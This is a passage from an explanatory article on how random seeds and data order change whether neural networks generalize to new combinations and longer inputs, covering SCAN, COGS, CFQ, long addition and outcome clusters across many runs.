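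Adding more examples of the original kind can lower accuracy. On MCD1, a network trained on 418 commands with counting sequences reached 97.8% accuracy on validation data. When Jiang and Bansal trained it on all 8,365 commands but supplied the sequences for only 418, accuracy was 72.7%. They suggest that the extra commands strengthened the network's tendency to memorize whole commands. They report no spread for these two figures, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

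### Models and seeds on COGS

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, pairs English sentences with logical forms, which are formal statements of who did what to whom. It tests 21 kinds of new combination. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) notes that 18 of these put familiar words into familiar structures where those words had not appeared before, and only three require new structures. In one of the 18, the training set contains "shark" only as a word on its own, and the test includes "A shark examined the child."

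Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, found that almost all the models they first tried exceeded 99% accuracy on in-distribution validation data, but accuracy on the new combinations ranged from 10% to 70%. The range covers different models, so it reflects differences in architecture and settings as well as chance.

The effect of the seed alone is smaller but still large. Ten seeds of one method scored between 54% and 73%. Each of the 21 kinds has 1,000 test sentences, so a 19-point difference is about the same as getting four more kinds entirely right.

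That method was a form of meta-learning. The network takes a trial step to reduce its error on one batch of training examples, and training also counts its error on a second batch after that step. This favours changes that help on both batches. Conklin and colleagues filled the second batch either at random or with examples similar to those in the first, hoping to discourage the network from memorizing long stretches of a sentence. They measured similarity by the number of word changes between two sentences, by shared word sequences, or by shared structure in the logical forms. The table gives mean accuracy on the new combinations and the standard deviation over ten runs, in percent.

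| Training | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.5 ± 4.5 | 58.6 ± 3.7 |
| Meta-learning, random second batch | 36.4 ± 3.6 | 64.4 ± 4.0 |
| Meta-learning, word changes | 36.4 ± 5.2 | 64.9 ± 6.3 |
| Meta-learning, word sequences | 36.8 ± 3.5 | 64.8 ± 5.5 |
| Meta-learning, logical structure | 41.0 ± 4.9 | 66.7 ± 4.4 |

With ordinary training, the two architectures' scores differ by 24 points, about five times the standard deviation of either. Settings also affect the scores. Conklin and colleagues quote 35% for Kim and Linzen's transformer, 24 points below their own transformer, although both groups used the same general architecture.

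Meta-learning raised the average but did not consistently make the runs more alike. For the transformer, the standard deviation was larger with every version of the method than with ordinary training, although ten runs are too few to establish a real increase. On SCAN, meta-learning with the word-change measure raised an LSTM's average on all three MCD splits. It narrowed the 95% confidence interval around the average from ±8.2 points to ±2.3 on MCD1, but widened it from ±0.4 to ±3.9 on MCD2.

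Models with similar averages can also have different abilities. Transformers trained with a random second batch averaged 64.4%, and those trained with one chosen by shared word sequences averaged 64.8%. But Conklin and colleagues found that the two versions did well on different kinds of combination.

Conklin and colleagues also noticed that some seeds did consistently better than others across their training methods. They give no figures for this, but it is plausible, because one seed can give several methods the same favourable start. It doesn't conflict with the SCAN results of Jiang and Bansal, where changing the split also changed the training data. A researcher could make a method look better by choosing its seeds, so Conklin and colleagues compared methods on the same seeds and used different seeds for choosing settings and for the final test.

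### Runs that fail together on CFQ

Keysers and colleagues also built a harder dataset, CFQ, with 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who made them. The network must translate each question into a database query. CFQ's generator uses 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN.

They trained an LSTM with attention, a transformer and a variant called the universal transformer, running each five times per experiment. All three exceeded 95% accuracy on a random split. On the MCD splits, which had about 96,000 training questions, they averaged 14.9%, 17.9% and 18.9%, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than ±1.4 points. The narrow intervals suggest that few runs did much better than others, although such differences were possible with averages this low.

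One test question is "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training set has 1,432 questions that join two verbs in this way and 909 that join two objects, but none that does both. One system produced a query that checked whether the director had directed both films and edited the first, but left out the condition that he had also edited the second.

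Failures were strongly correlated across runs. On the first MCD split, accuracy ranged from 29% to 37%, and all 15 runs failed on about 5,000 of the 12,000 test questions. If each run had independently had a one-in-three chance of answering each question correctly, all 15 would have failed on only about 27.

Two runs that fail on the same question can still give different wrong answers. A query with five conditions can be wrong because it omits any one of them, adds another or assigns a role to the wrong person. Depending on the architecture, between 43% and 49% of the answers on this split omitted at least one condition, which shows that the runs made a similar kind of mistake. But two runs that omit different conditions write different queries. Keysers and colleagues do not report how often two runs wrote the same wrong query, so we cannot tell from their results whether the runs learned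 a common wrong rule or merely found the same questions difficult.

### Spread in results from 2025 and 2026

All these benchmark scores date from 2018 to 2021, and most come from small networks trained only on the benchmark, so they don't show what current systems can do. The few later results that report more than one seed suggest that the spread between seeds remains large when networks learn from examples alone. The spread is small in one case where the experimenters also described the task's structure to the network.

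*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) tests transformers on SCAN and other data, and describes the variance across seeds as "very high in most of our results". Each experiment used one choice of settings, so differences in settings can't explain the variance. *COGITAO* (2025), which tests new combinations of familiar operations on images, reports less variation. Across three seeds, results differed by up to 15% in a few experiments and were similar in the rest. However, three runs can easily miss a rare outcome, as the search over 50,000 runs on the lookup tables shows.

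By contrast, *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% on SCAN for MIRAGE, with a standard error of 0.24 points over four runs. With four runs, the standard deviation is twice the standard error, so individual runs typically differed from the average by about half a point. MIRAGE trained on randomly generated grammars and received a specification of SCAN's grammar at test time, so it had far less to infer than a model that sees only commands and actions. In the same paper, transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer sequences and new command patterns.

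*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) tests a system on COGS and its successor SLOG, which adds 17 kinds of new structure, such as deeper nesting and phrases in new positions. It gives COGS scores for only one seed, so they don't show how much results vary between seeds. That run scored 100% on all 18 kinds of new word use and 0% on one kind of new structure, in which a phrase such as "beside the table" describes the subject, though in training such phrases describe only objects. The paper attributes the failure to an operation missing from the training data. If so, other seeds should fail on the same structure, but testing this would take more runs.

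## Inputs longer than any in training

A limit on the length of training examples can leave more than one rule consistent with the data, just as a missing combination can. If no training example has more than 40 digits, any procedure that adds correctly up to 40 digits fits the data, whatever it does with a 41st digit.

### Why short sums don't settle long ones

To add two numbers by hand, a person starts with the units, adds the digits in each column plus any carry, and moves left until no digits remain. A network could learn this general procedure, or it could learn a separate step for each column it saw in training. If the training numbers have at most three digits, both procedures have the same expected loss on the training distribution. For example, both turn 358 + 467 into 825. Given 2358 + 1467, the general procedure produces 3825, but the other has no step for the fourth column and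 might stop at 825.

Zhou and colleagues divide addition into two steps, finding the two digits that belong together and adding them with the carry. The second step has only 200 cases (ten digits times ten digits, with or without a carry), all of which can occur in short sums. Greater length therefore mainly risks errors in the first step. When the researchers trained transformers on sums of up to ten digits and tested them on eleven, a common error was to use digits adjacent to the correct ones.

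A transformer processes all the symbols at once and usually gets their order from a position encoding. An absolute encoding gives each position its own code, and if the code for position 50 never appeared in training, the network has not learned how to use it. Relative encodings use the distance between two symbols instead, but matching digits are further apart in a long sum than in a short one, so the distances can also be new.

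The choice of positional encoding can greatly affect accuracy on longer inputs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a different task. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour and swap in pairs, and the network must work out who ends up with which ball. The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, in this case as many times as there are swaps. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, the smallest version scored 100% on new examples of those lengths, both with an absolute encoding and with none. On 11 to 19 swaps, it averaged 90.6% without an encoding and 18.0% with the absolute one. These results are consistent with the absolute encoding leading the network to tie its procedure to the positions it had seen, but the researchers did not examine the networks' internals to confirm this.

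Sometimes none of what a model has learned transfers to longer inputs. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained on modular arithmetic scored at or close to chance on sequences twice as long as the longest in training.

### Ten runs on 100-digit addition

Zhou and colleagues looked for a format for addition problems that would help a transformer find the right digits at any length. They reversed the digits of each number, so that 42 + 39 = 81 became 24 + 93 = 18. Because the network writes its answer from left to right, in the usual order it would have to write the highest digit before working out the carries.

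They also added index hints, labels that mark each digit's column. With hints, the reversed sum reads a2b4 + a9b3 = a1b8, and the network can match digits by their letters. Each example used a consecutive run of labels from a fixed list of 102, starting at a random place. Training could therefore cover the whole list even though no number had more than 40 digits.

Their best relative position encoding, FIRE, divides roughly the logarithm of the distance between two symbols by the logarithm of the later symbol's position. A small learned function turns this ratio into an adjustment to the attention weights. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 for inputs of any length. During training, the researchers also drew the position numbers at random, in increasing order, from a range longer than any test input.

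The network had 25 million weights and trained on 30 million sums of 1 to 40 digits. It was tested on 1,000 sums at each length, up to 100 digits, and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The best of ten runs exceeded 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

All ten runs trained on the same examples in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. After 10,000 of the 50,000 training steps, every run had a training loss close to zero, and all were perfectly accurate at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Two of the ten FIRE runs in the error analysis had near-zero accuracy on 100-digit sums. Accuracy on long sums also shifted considerably between checks on the same run, so part of the difference between runs depends on when training stops.

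The usual remedies did little to make the runs more alike. Variance between runs did not drop noticeably with a network of 268 million weights. Stronger weight decay slightly improved the chance of a good run, while a dropout rate of 0.2 severely reduced accuracy on long sums.

Longer training examples helped more. In their best runs, networks trained on up to 10 digits did not get beyond 10, those trained on up to 20 reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. The distance they reached past the training limit grew much faster than the limit. Training on longer sums rules out more of the procedures that work only for the first few columns, but it can't rule out one that fails just past the training limit.

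### Crossing starting weights with data orders

Only the starting weights were meant to vary across the ten runs, so different starting weights are enough to produce different results on long sums. To study the effect of data order, Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data, for 15 runs. Accuracy varied considerably between data orders even when the starting weights were the same. Changing either the starting weights or the data order is therefore enough to change the results, as Li and colleagues also found on the parenthesis task.

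The crossing also suggests that the two sources interact. Some starting weights, which Zhou and colleagues compare to a lucky ticket, gave good results that changed little with the data order, while others were much more sensitive to it. If they do interact, one can't assign a fixed share of the variation to each source, because the effect of reordering the data depends on the starting weights.

Three sets of weights are too few to establish that such tickets exist. If every run had a 70% chance of doing well, whatever its starting weights, a given set would do well under all five data orders about 17% of the time, and at least one of three sets would do so about 42% of the time. A stronger test would train the apparently lucky weights on many new orders. Liška and colleagues did something similar on the lookup tables and found no advantage, but they used a much smaller recurrent network.

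### What the best run leaves out

The main curves in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of position encodings show the best of ten runs. The best run is enough to show whether a transformer can learn to add 100-digit numbers from 40-digit examples, but not how likely another run is to succeed. If each run had only a one-in-five chance of exceeding 98% accuracy, the best of ten would still exceed it 89% of the time.

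Reporting the best run also favours methods whose scores vary more between runs. For normally distributed scores, the highest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A method with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 points would therefore be reported at about 91%, while one with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points would be reported at about 88%. Zhou and colleagues plot all ten runs for each encoding in an appendix and make the fragility one of their main findings, but their headline curve doesn't show the variation.

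Choosing the best run also requires long sums with known answers. An experimenter can generate these for a synthetic task, but someone who needed the network because the long answers were unknown could not identify the good run, since all ten perform alike on the lengths seen in training.

The same kind of selection can strengthen a negative result. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tests transformers on regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. For each language, it averages the five best seeds among those with 100% in-distribution accuracy. The transformers consistently failed at greater lengths on languages outside C-RASP, a class defined by a simple programming language for describing what transformers compute. If even the five best seeds fail, the choice of seeds can't explain the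 failure. Where the selected seeds succeed, their average overstates how well an ordinary run performs.

### Longer examples from related tasks

A network can sometimes add longer numbers than it was trained to add if its training includes related tasks at the greater length. *Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on reversed addition of up to 16 digits alongside other tasks of up to 32 digits.

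In one experiment, the other tasks were two halves of addition. The first adds each column and drops the carry, and the second marks the columns that receive a carry. For 58 + 67, written in reverse as 85 + 76, the first task gives 510 and the second gives 011. Adding these column by column gives 521, which is 125 in reverse. A network that has mastered both tasks at 32 digits can therefore do both parts of 32-digit addition, though it has seen no examples of 32-digit addition itself.

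Cai and colleagues trained five runs on each combination of tasks. Runs trained on addition alone performed poorly beyond 16 digits. Among runs also trained on related tasks with longer inputs, some added correctly well beyond 16 digits, often up to the lengths used for the related tasks, while others did much worse.

During training, accuracy rose quickly for sums of up to 16 digits and then stayed stable. From 17 to 32 digits, it fluctuated strongly. Beyond 32 digits, where none of the tasks had any training examples, it remained low.

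Accuracy on long sums did not improve when the longer task was to copy the first of the two numbers, which uses the same format but involves no adding. Seeing longer inputs was therefore not enough by itself. Transfer was strongest when the maximum training lengths for the two kinds of task were within a factor of two of each other.

None of the related tasks includes the answer to a long addition problem, so a procedure that adds correctly only up to 16 digits still fits all the training data. The related tasks make the network more likely to learn the general procedure, much as the copied sentences in Qin and colleagues' experiments changed which rule for questions a network learned. In both cases, the bias was sometimes too weak for every run to learn the same rule.

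Cai and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head with its average and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. At points in training where long addition went well, addition and the longer, related task tended to depend on the same heads. They did not find this pattern with the copying task. The addition result suggests that a run succeeds when addition reuses what the network has learned for the longer task, but it is a correlation over the course of training and doesn't show which came first.

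Cai and colleagues attribute the variation between runs entirely to the starting weights, because they kept the dataset the same. This is reasonable for their runs if the examples also came in the same order. But an experiment with a fixed data order can't measure the effect of changing that order, and Zhou and colleagues found the effect to be large, so starting weights may not be the main source of variation in general.

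### A smaller spread with the same average

Goo and colleagues tried to reduce the variation by changing the network. They trained networks to compute a running sum modulo 5 on sequences of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 80, where guessing scores 20%. The baseline combined a recurrent memory with attention that reached back only five positions. In one variant, the top layer could also use the last 40 proposed changes to the network's memory to add a small, bounded correction to the current change.

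Over seven seeds, the baseline averaged 69.21% accuracy at length 80, with a standard deviation of 22.42 points. The variant averaged 70.81%, with a standard deviation of 8.26 points. The standard deviation fell by 63%, while the average rose by less than two points. The table shows the accuracy of each run in percent.

| Seed | Baseline, length 40 | Baseline, length 80 | Variant, length 80 | Baseline, length 160 |
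|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 98.93 | 83.40 | 79.88 | 58.59 |
| 43 | 100.00 | 85.64 | 68.46 | 23.63 |
| 44 | 98.34 | 44.14 | 65.72 | 19.53 |
| 45 | 99.02 | 86.33 | 77.83 | 53.52 |
| 46 | 98.14 | 33.11 | 62.21 | 18.36 |
| 47 | 98.44 | 86.62 | 80.08 | 33.01 |
| 48 | 98.44 | 65.23 | 61.52 | 26.37 |

The variant raised the two weakest seeds by 22 and 29 points but lowered the other five, one of them by 17 points. It made the runs more similar without making a typical run more accurate. Someone who could train several networks and check them on long sequences would do better with the baseline, whose four best runs all beat the variant's best.

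Seven runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Goo and colleagues also compared three sizes of the correction on seeds 42 to 44 and chose one partly because it gave a small spread. Those three seeds are among the seven, which could exaggerate the effect. But on the other four seeds, the standard deviation still falls from about 25 points to about 10, so the choice of size is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

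The correction seems to matter more during learning than afterwards. Switching it off in the trained networks barely changed the average at length 80, which was 70.62%. Adding ordinary attention over the last 40 positions to the top layer instead worked slightly better, with an average of 74.75% and a standard deviation of 6.24. The smaller spread is therefore not specific to attention over memory changes.

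All three designs failed on much longer sequences, averaging 30% to 33% accuracy at length 160 and 21% to 23% at length 320, which is close to guessing. The runs from seeds 42 and 43 differed by about two points at length 80 but by 35 points at length 160, so similar accuracy at one unfamiliar length doesn't guarantee similar accuracy at the next.

A small spread can also mean that every run has failed. When Goo and colleagues put the ordinary long-range attention in the bottom layer instead, three runs averaged 98.37% at length 40. At length 80, all three were at chance, averaging 19.40% with a standard deviation of 0.48 points.

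Jung and colleagues report a similar difference in spread for a larger version of their ball-swapping network, with six layers in the repeated block. On 11 to 19 swaps, just beyond the training range, every run scored above 95%. On 20 to 40 swaps, three seeds without a position encoding scored 29.4%, 17.8% and 10.8%. With an encoding that gave every swap the same position code, the scores were 20.6%, 17.8% and 21.2%. The averages are almost equal, but the standard deviation is 9.4 points without the encoding and 1.8 with it.

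Three runs per condition are very few for comparing spreads. If the two conditions had the same true spread and scores were normally distributed, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. Another encoding that alternated between two position codes had a higher average (27.3%) and a standard deviation of 6.9. When these networks had to track 40 to 80 swaps, accuracy was close to zero for every seed.

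### Networks that succeed on every seed

Some networks generalize far beyond the training length on every seed tested. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) trained recurrent networks on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. The tasks were to track a running sum modulo 2, a running sum modulo 6, or the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements. For each run, they recorded the longest tested length at which accuracy was still at least 90%.

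Their main table gives the best of three seeds, but they also report the average and standard deviation. The table below compares these figures for some of the two-layer networks on the three-object task. A 0 means the network did not learn even the training lengths.

| Network | Best seed | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Negative Mamba | 200 | 133 ± 58 |
| Token-gated | 1,000 | 467 ± 462 |
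| State-gated | 1,000 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| tanh | 1,000 | 1,000 ± 0 |

The state-gated and tanh networks reached length 1,000 on all three seeds, for all three tasks and with either one or two layers. The token-gated network's average and standard deviation imply that one run reached 1,000 and the other two only 200, so the best seed alone would make all three networks look equally good.

In the tanh and state-gated networks, but not in the other three, the effect of a change in the memory depends on what the memory already holds. Chung and colleagues argue that this dependence lets a network correct small errors before they accumulate.

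For these results, Chung and colleagues searched over memory sizes and learning rates and used the setting that gave the best result, breaking ties by the highest average across seeds. This selection doesn't account for the contrast. With enough settings to choose from, some would succeed on all three seeds by luck, but the settings for the other networks were selected the same way, and most of the networks that went beyond the training length still varied between seeds.

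Other kinds of network can also succeed consistently. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tests a looped transformer on chains of reasoning with more steps than in training, and finds generally strong results on all three seeds of its main design. Three seeds can't rule out occasional failures, however, because a design that failed on one seed in five would still succeed on all three about half the time.

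A large sample of long inputs can also miss errors. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) recounts that the Neural GPU, an older network for arithmetic, could generalize to 2,000-digit numbers, but only with a few seeds and settings. Even then, all the trained networks failed on certain highly structured, symmetric examples. Randomly chosen digits would almost never produce such examples, so a run could score perfectly on a random 2,000-digit test without having learned to add every pair of numbers.

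## Different rules, or one rule carried out with different precision

When one run adds 100-digit numbers correctly and another fails, the failing run may have learned a different rule that works only up to the training length. Or both runs may follow the general procedure, with one misreading digits slightly more often. Either explanation could produce the same scores on long sums.

Greater precision would fix a weaker run that occasionally misreads a digit, but it would not help one that applies the wrong rule.

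### Small errors that add up

Suppose that an answer takes n steps and is right only if every step is right. A run gets each step right with probability q, and a mistake at one step has no effect on the others. The chance of getting the first two steps right is then q · q, and the chance of getting all n right is

A(n) = q^n.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a proof and adds that A(n) is at most e^(−εn), where ε = 1 − q is the error rate per step. When ε is small, A(n) nearly equals this bound, so accuracy halves about every 0.69/ε steps. The table compares two runs that follow the same rule with slightly different precision.

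| Length n | q = 0.9999 | q = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 81.9% |
| 400 | 96.1% | 44.9% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 13.5% |

At length 10, an experimenter might describe both runs as near-perfect. At length 400 they are 51 points apart.

The two runs already differ at length 10, where one would make about one error on 1,000 test inputs and the other about 20. If q is the same at every length, accuracy at a familiar length m predicts accuracy at any other length n, because A(n) = A(m)^(n/m). Runs with different constant error rates therefore can't have exactly the same accuracy on familiar inputs, though runs that follow different rules can.

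This prediction fails badly for some of the runs in earlier sections. On the symbol-rewriting task of Weber and colleagues, seed 10000 gave valid outputs for 99.86% of familiar inputs, which require 15 to 30 letters. With a constant error rate per letter, it should have scored at least 99.5% on the long inputs, which require at most 45 letters, but it scored 0.15%. All ten of Zhou and colleagues' addition runs were perfect up to 40 digits, yet some got nearly every 100-digit sum wrong.

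The assumption of independent steps leaves out several effects, including that one mistake can make the next more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If a single mistake already makes the answer wrong, these extra errors don't change whole-answer accuracy, and q should be the chance that a step is correct when all the earlier steps were correct. An average over all steps would include the extra errors and make the predicted accuracy too low.

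Errors can also be concentrated on certain inputs. If half the inputs have an error rate of 0.4% per step and the other half have none, the average q is still 0.998, but accuracy at length 400 is 60% instead of 44.9%. On some tasks, such as keeping a running sum modulo 5, two mistakes can also cancel out.

The most important omission here is that the error rate may change with length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that language models become less accurate at individual steps as a task goes on, partly because the context is longer and partly because it contains their own earlier mistakes. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) fits its results with an error rate that can grow exponentially with length, which makes accuracy drop suddenly instead of gradually.

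### How attention can lose precision with length

An attention head's output is a weighted average over the symbols it can attend to. Averages over more items vary less, so a head's output can vary less from one input to the next as the inputs get longer.

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) argue in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* that a change in the outputs of attention heads hurts accuracy on long inputs. The later parts of the network learned to use head outputs with a certain spread, but longer inputs produce outputs with a smaller spread and a shifted average. A head could therefore look for the right item and still pass on a value that the rest of the network handles badly.

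The variance of an attention head's output provably tends to zero as length grows if the symbols are drawn independently from one distribution over a finite vocabulary and their average value is zero. Ordinary text doesn't satisfy these conditions, but in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, the standard deviation of a head's output still clearly fell with length on ordinary sentences. On random symbols without a position encoding, it fell roughly as one over the square root of the length, so it roughly halved each time the length quadrupled.

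To study the effect on accuracy, they trained transformers with one layer and one attention head on sets of up to 16 items and tested them on sets of up to 16,384. In one task, the network had to retrieve the item with the highest value. The order of the items made no difference, so position encodings could not have caused the errors. The table shows average accuracy over 100 seeds, next to the accuracy predicted from the result at length 16 by assuming a constant error rate.

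| Length | Measured accuracy | Predicted by q^n |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 64 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 256 | 93.7% | 93.8% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 77.4% |
| 4,096 | 44.2% | 35.8% |
| 16,384 | 20.8% | 1.7% |

The formula fits almost exactly up to length 1,024, although this network answers in one pass, without a sequence of steps. A curve of this shape therefore doesn't show that a network works step by step. The formula may fit because each additional item has about the same small chance of being too close to the highest for the network to tell the two apart.

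The researchers also added layer normalization after the attention head, which rescales its output to a standard average and spread. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.0% at length 1,024, and from 20.8% to 22.6% at length 16,384. Layer normalization removes only part of the shift, so these modest gains don't show how much of the decline the shift causes. The results are also averaged over seeds, so they don't show whether some runs tolerate the shift better than others, which would make runs diverge on long inputs even if they had learned the same rule.

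Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also trace errors to attention. They argue that small inaccuracies accumulate until they cross a threshold and the network produces a wrong symbol. From this they derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, which represent the noise rate and the number of plausible wrong symbols. The formula closely fits the accuracy of three large language models on various repetitive tasks, though it deviates in some cases. On this account, a model can fail on long inputs without switching to a different procedure.

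The failures just past the training length rule out a constant error rate, but a single rule whose error rate rises quickly could still explain them.

### Two clusters across hundreds of runs

If runs follow the same rule but differ in many small ways that affect precision, their scores should form a continuous range. If some runs learn a general rule and others a limited one, the scores should form clusters. Ten runs are usually too few to tell these patterns apart.

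In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on addition and counting. For addition, they trained 200 models per size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using reversed digits and index hints like those of Zhou and colleagues. In the counting task, the model is given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must output 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. They trained 250 models per size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60.

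At many sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high one. A constant error rate per step can't explain the low cluster if the runs were accurate in training. At a constant rate, a run with 99% accuracy on 35-digit sums would score 98.9% on 40-digit sums, and one with 99% accuracy on counts of 30 would score 98% on counts of 60.

A rising error rate is harder to rule out, because exact-match scoring can create clusters by itself. Suppose that the runs' error rates per digit on 40-digit sums are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001% to 100%. Even so, about half the runs would get over 90% of the sums right, about a quarter would get under 10% right, and only about a quarter would fall in between.

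Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous error measure. The loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct symbol. They took the largest loss in each answer and averaged it over the test inputs. If a network assigns the correct digit a probability of 0.999 at 39 positions and 0.01 at one, the largest loss is 4.6. If that one probability rises to 0.1, the largest loss falls to 2.3, even though the network may still choose the wrong digit and score zero by exact match. The average loss over all 40 digits would be only about 0.12 in the first case, which would hide the failure.

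Each loss was calculated with the correct earlier symbols in place, so one mistake could not cause others. The addition runs still formed two clusters. On counting, the failures formed a wide bump instead of a narrow peak.

This answers the objection that exact-match scoring created the clusters, at least for addition, but it doesn't show that the two groups follow different rules. Under Raju and Netrapalli's threshold account, for example, runs that follow the same rule might also fall into two groups, depending on whether their accumulated error crosses the threshold at length 40.

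### Success becomes more likely in larger models

An average score combines the share of runs that succeed with the average accuracy of those runs. Zhao and colleagues measured the two separately, counting an addition run as successful if it scored above 20%. As networks grew, both quantities generally rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Such a jump is expected when scores form two clusters, because a small rise in the share of successful runs, such as from 45% to 55%, changes the most common outcome from failure to success.

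Someone who trains one network at each size could see a sudden jump, a smooth rise or even a temporary decline, depending on the seeds. Using the same seed number at each size doesn't help, because the starting weights it produces for a small network aren't meaningfully related to those for a large one.

Larger networks weren't always more likely to succeed. On counting, widening a four-layer network first lowered the average score, then raised it. The average among successful runs (those scoring above 50%) rose throughout, so the dip came entirely from fewer runs succeeding. If extra width only made every run more or less precise, it would be odd for the successful runs to improve while more runs failed. This supports the view that the two clusters are distinct outcomes.

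One-layer networks failed to count at length 60 in every run and at every width tested, although all were near-perfect at length 30. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence of a minimum capacity, with one layer being enough to learn a procedure that works at the training lengths but not one that works at twice the length. A network that can't learn the general rule will fail at the longer length whatever its seed.

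However, these failures don't show whether one-layer networks can't represent the general rule or just never learn it in training. One test would be to train them on counts of 60. If they succeeded, they could at least represent a procedure that works at both lengths. Zhao and colleagues also don't identify the rule the one-layer runs learned instead.

Their experiment on forming English questions is more informative about rules because the two rules give different answers on the test sentences. They trained 80 runs per configuration on a version of the data from Qin and colleagues. When 90% of the copied sentences were interrupted by a clause, the three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, scored by the main-clause rule. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some scored 0%, as the first-auxiliary rule predicts. The extra layers made each run more consistent, but the runs did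 not all follow the same rule.

### Clusters in pretrained models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing ones. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture.

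With 5% multiple-choice questions, most runs scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster of runs remained near 0% and the other scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. A larger version of the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored around or above 25% on every run with only 10% multiple-choice questions. The paper gives both 80 and 20 as the number of runs for that model.

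The losses on the multiple-choice questions also formed clusters, but the training losses did not, so the split was specific to the task. But these clusters differed mainly in whether a run had learned the answer format, so they are weak evidence of which rule the runs used to choose answers.

In one image study, the order of training examples alone appears to have split runs into two groups. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. They started every run from the same weights, those of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and report that seeds differed only in how examples were grouped into batches.

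After training on pairs of squiggles, four of five runs of a vision transformer reached nearly 100% on most tests with handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. The fifth was substantially worse on all three. Two of five runs of a convolutional network trained on handwritten characters were also weaker. No other configuration showed a gap on all three unfamiliar sets. Five runs are too few to establish that runs fall into two clusters, but the same runs did badly on every unfamiliar set, so the gap probably isn't an accident of one test.

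### Chance in the learning of attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for all-or-nothing outcomes. The paper examines Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

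In one test, the model had to complete a repeated string of symbols. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. At the two largest sizes, all ten seeds did, but at different points in training. The probability of the correct symbol stayed very low for thousands of steps, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. Larger models made the jump earlier on average.

The jump coincided with a change in attention. In one model, for example, one head began to attend to the previous symbol, and another to the symbol to copy. To test whether such changes caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention weights of 16 heads from just after the jump and inserted them into the copy of the model saved just before it, leaving the rest of that copy unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement.

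They then used a synthetic task with a known correct attention pattern. The input is 16 random bits. Each of the 16 output bits depends on three fixed input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A one-layer transformer learned the output bits abruptly, and different seeds learned them in different orders and at different times. When the researchers pushed the attention weights towards the correct positions, the transformer learned the task almost immediately. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right positions.

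More attention heads also improved learning on this task. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so more heads give more chances to find it. If each head had a 10% chance, a network with one head would find the pattern 10% of the time and a network with eight heads 57% of the time. This would produce a gradual rise in the probability of success, like the one Zhao and colleagues found on addition. Independent search doesn't explain why a wider network sometimes did worse on counting, or why one-layer networks couldn't count to greater lengths with any number of heads.

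These experiments also measure whether a model learns a pattern by a certain point in training, not how it generalizes after mastering the training data. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, a limited rule may already work at every training length, so training puts little pressure on the model to find the pattern that a general rule needs. The explanation is therefore plausible but untested for disagreement outside the training distribution.

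### Telling the explanations apart

A trained network that always chooses its most probable symbol gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. Its error rate is therefore the share of inputs it always gets wrong. Strictly speaking, a run that errs on 0.2% of steps follows a slightly different rule from the one that generated the data. It still makes sense to call the run imprecise if its errors are rare and scattered. If they have a simple description, such as "every digit past column 40", it is more useful to say the run learned another rule.

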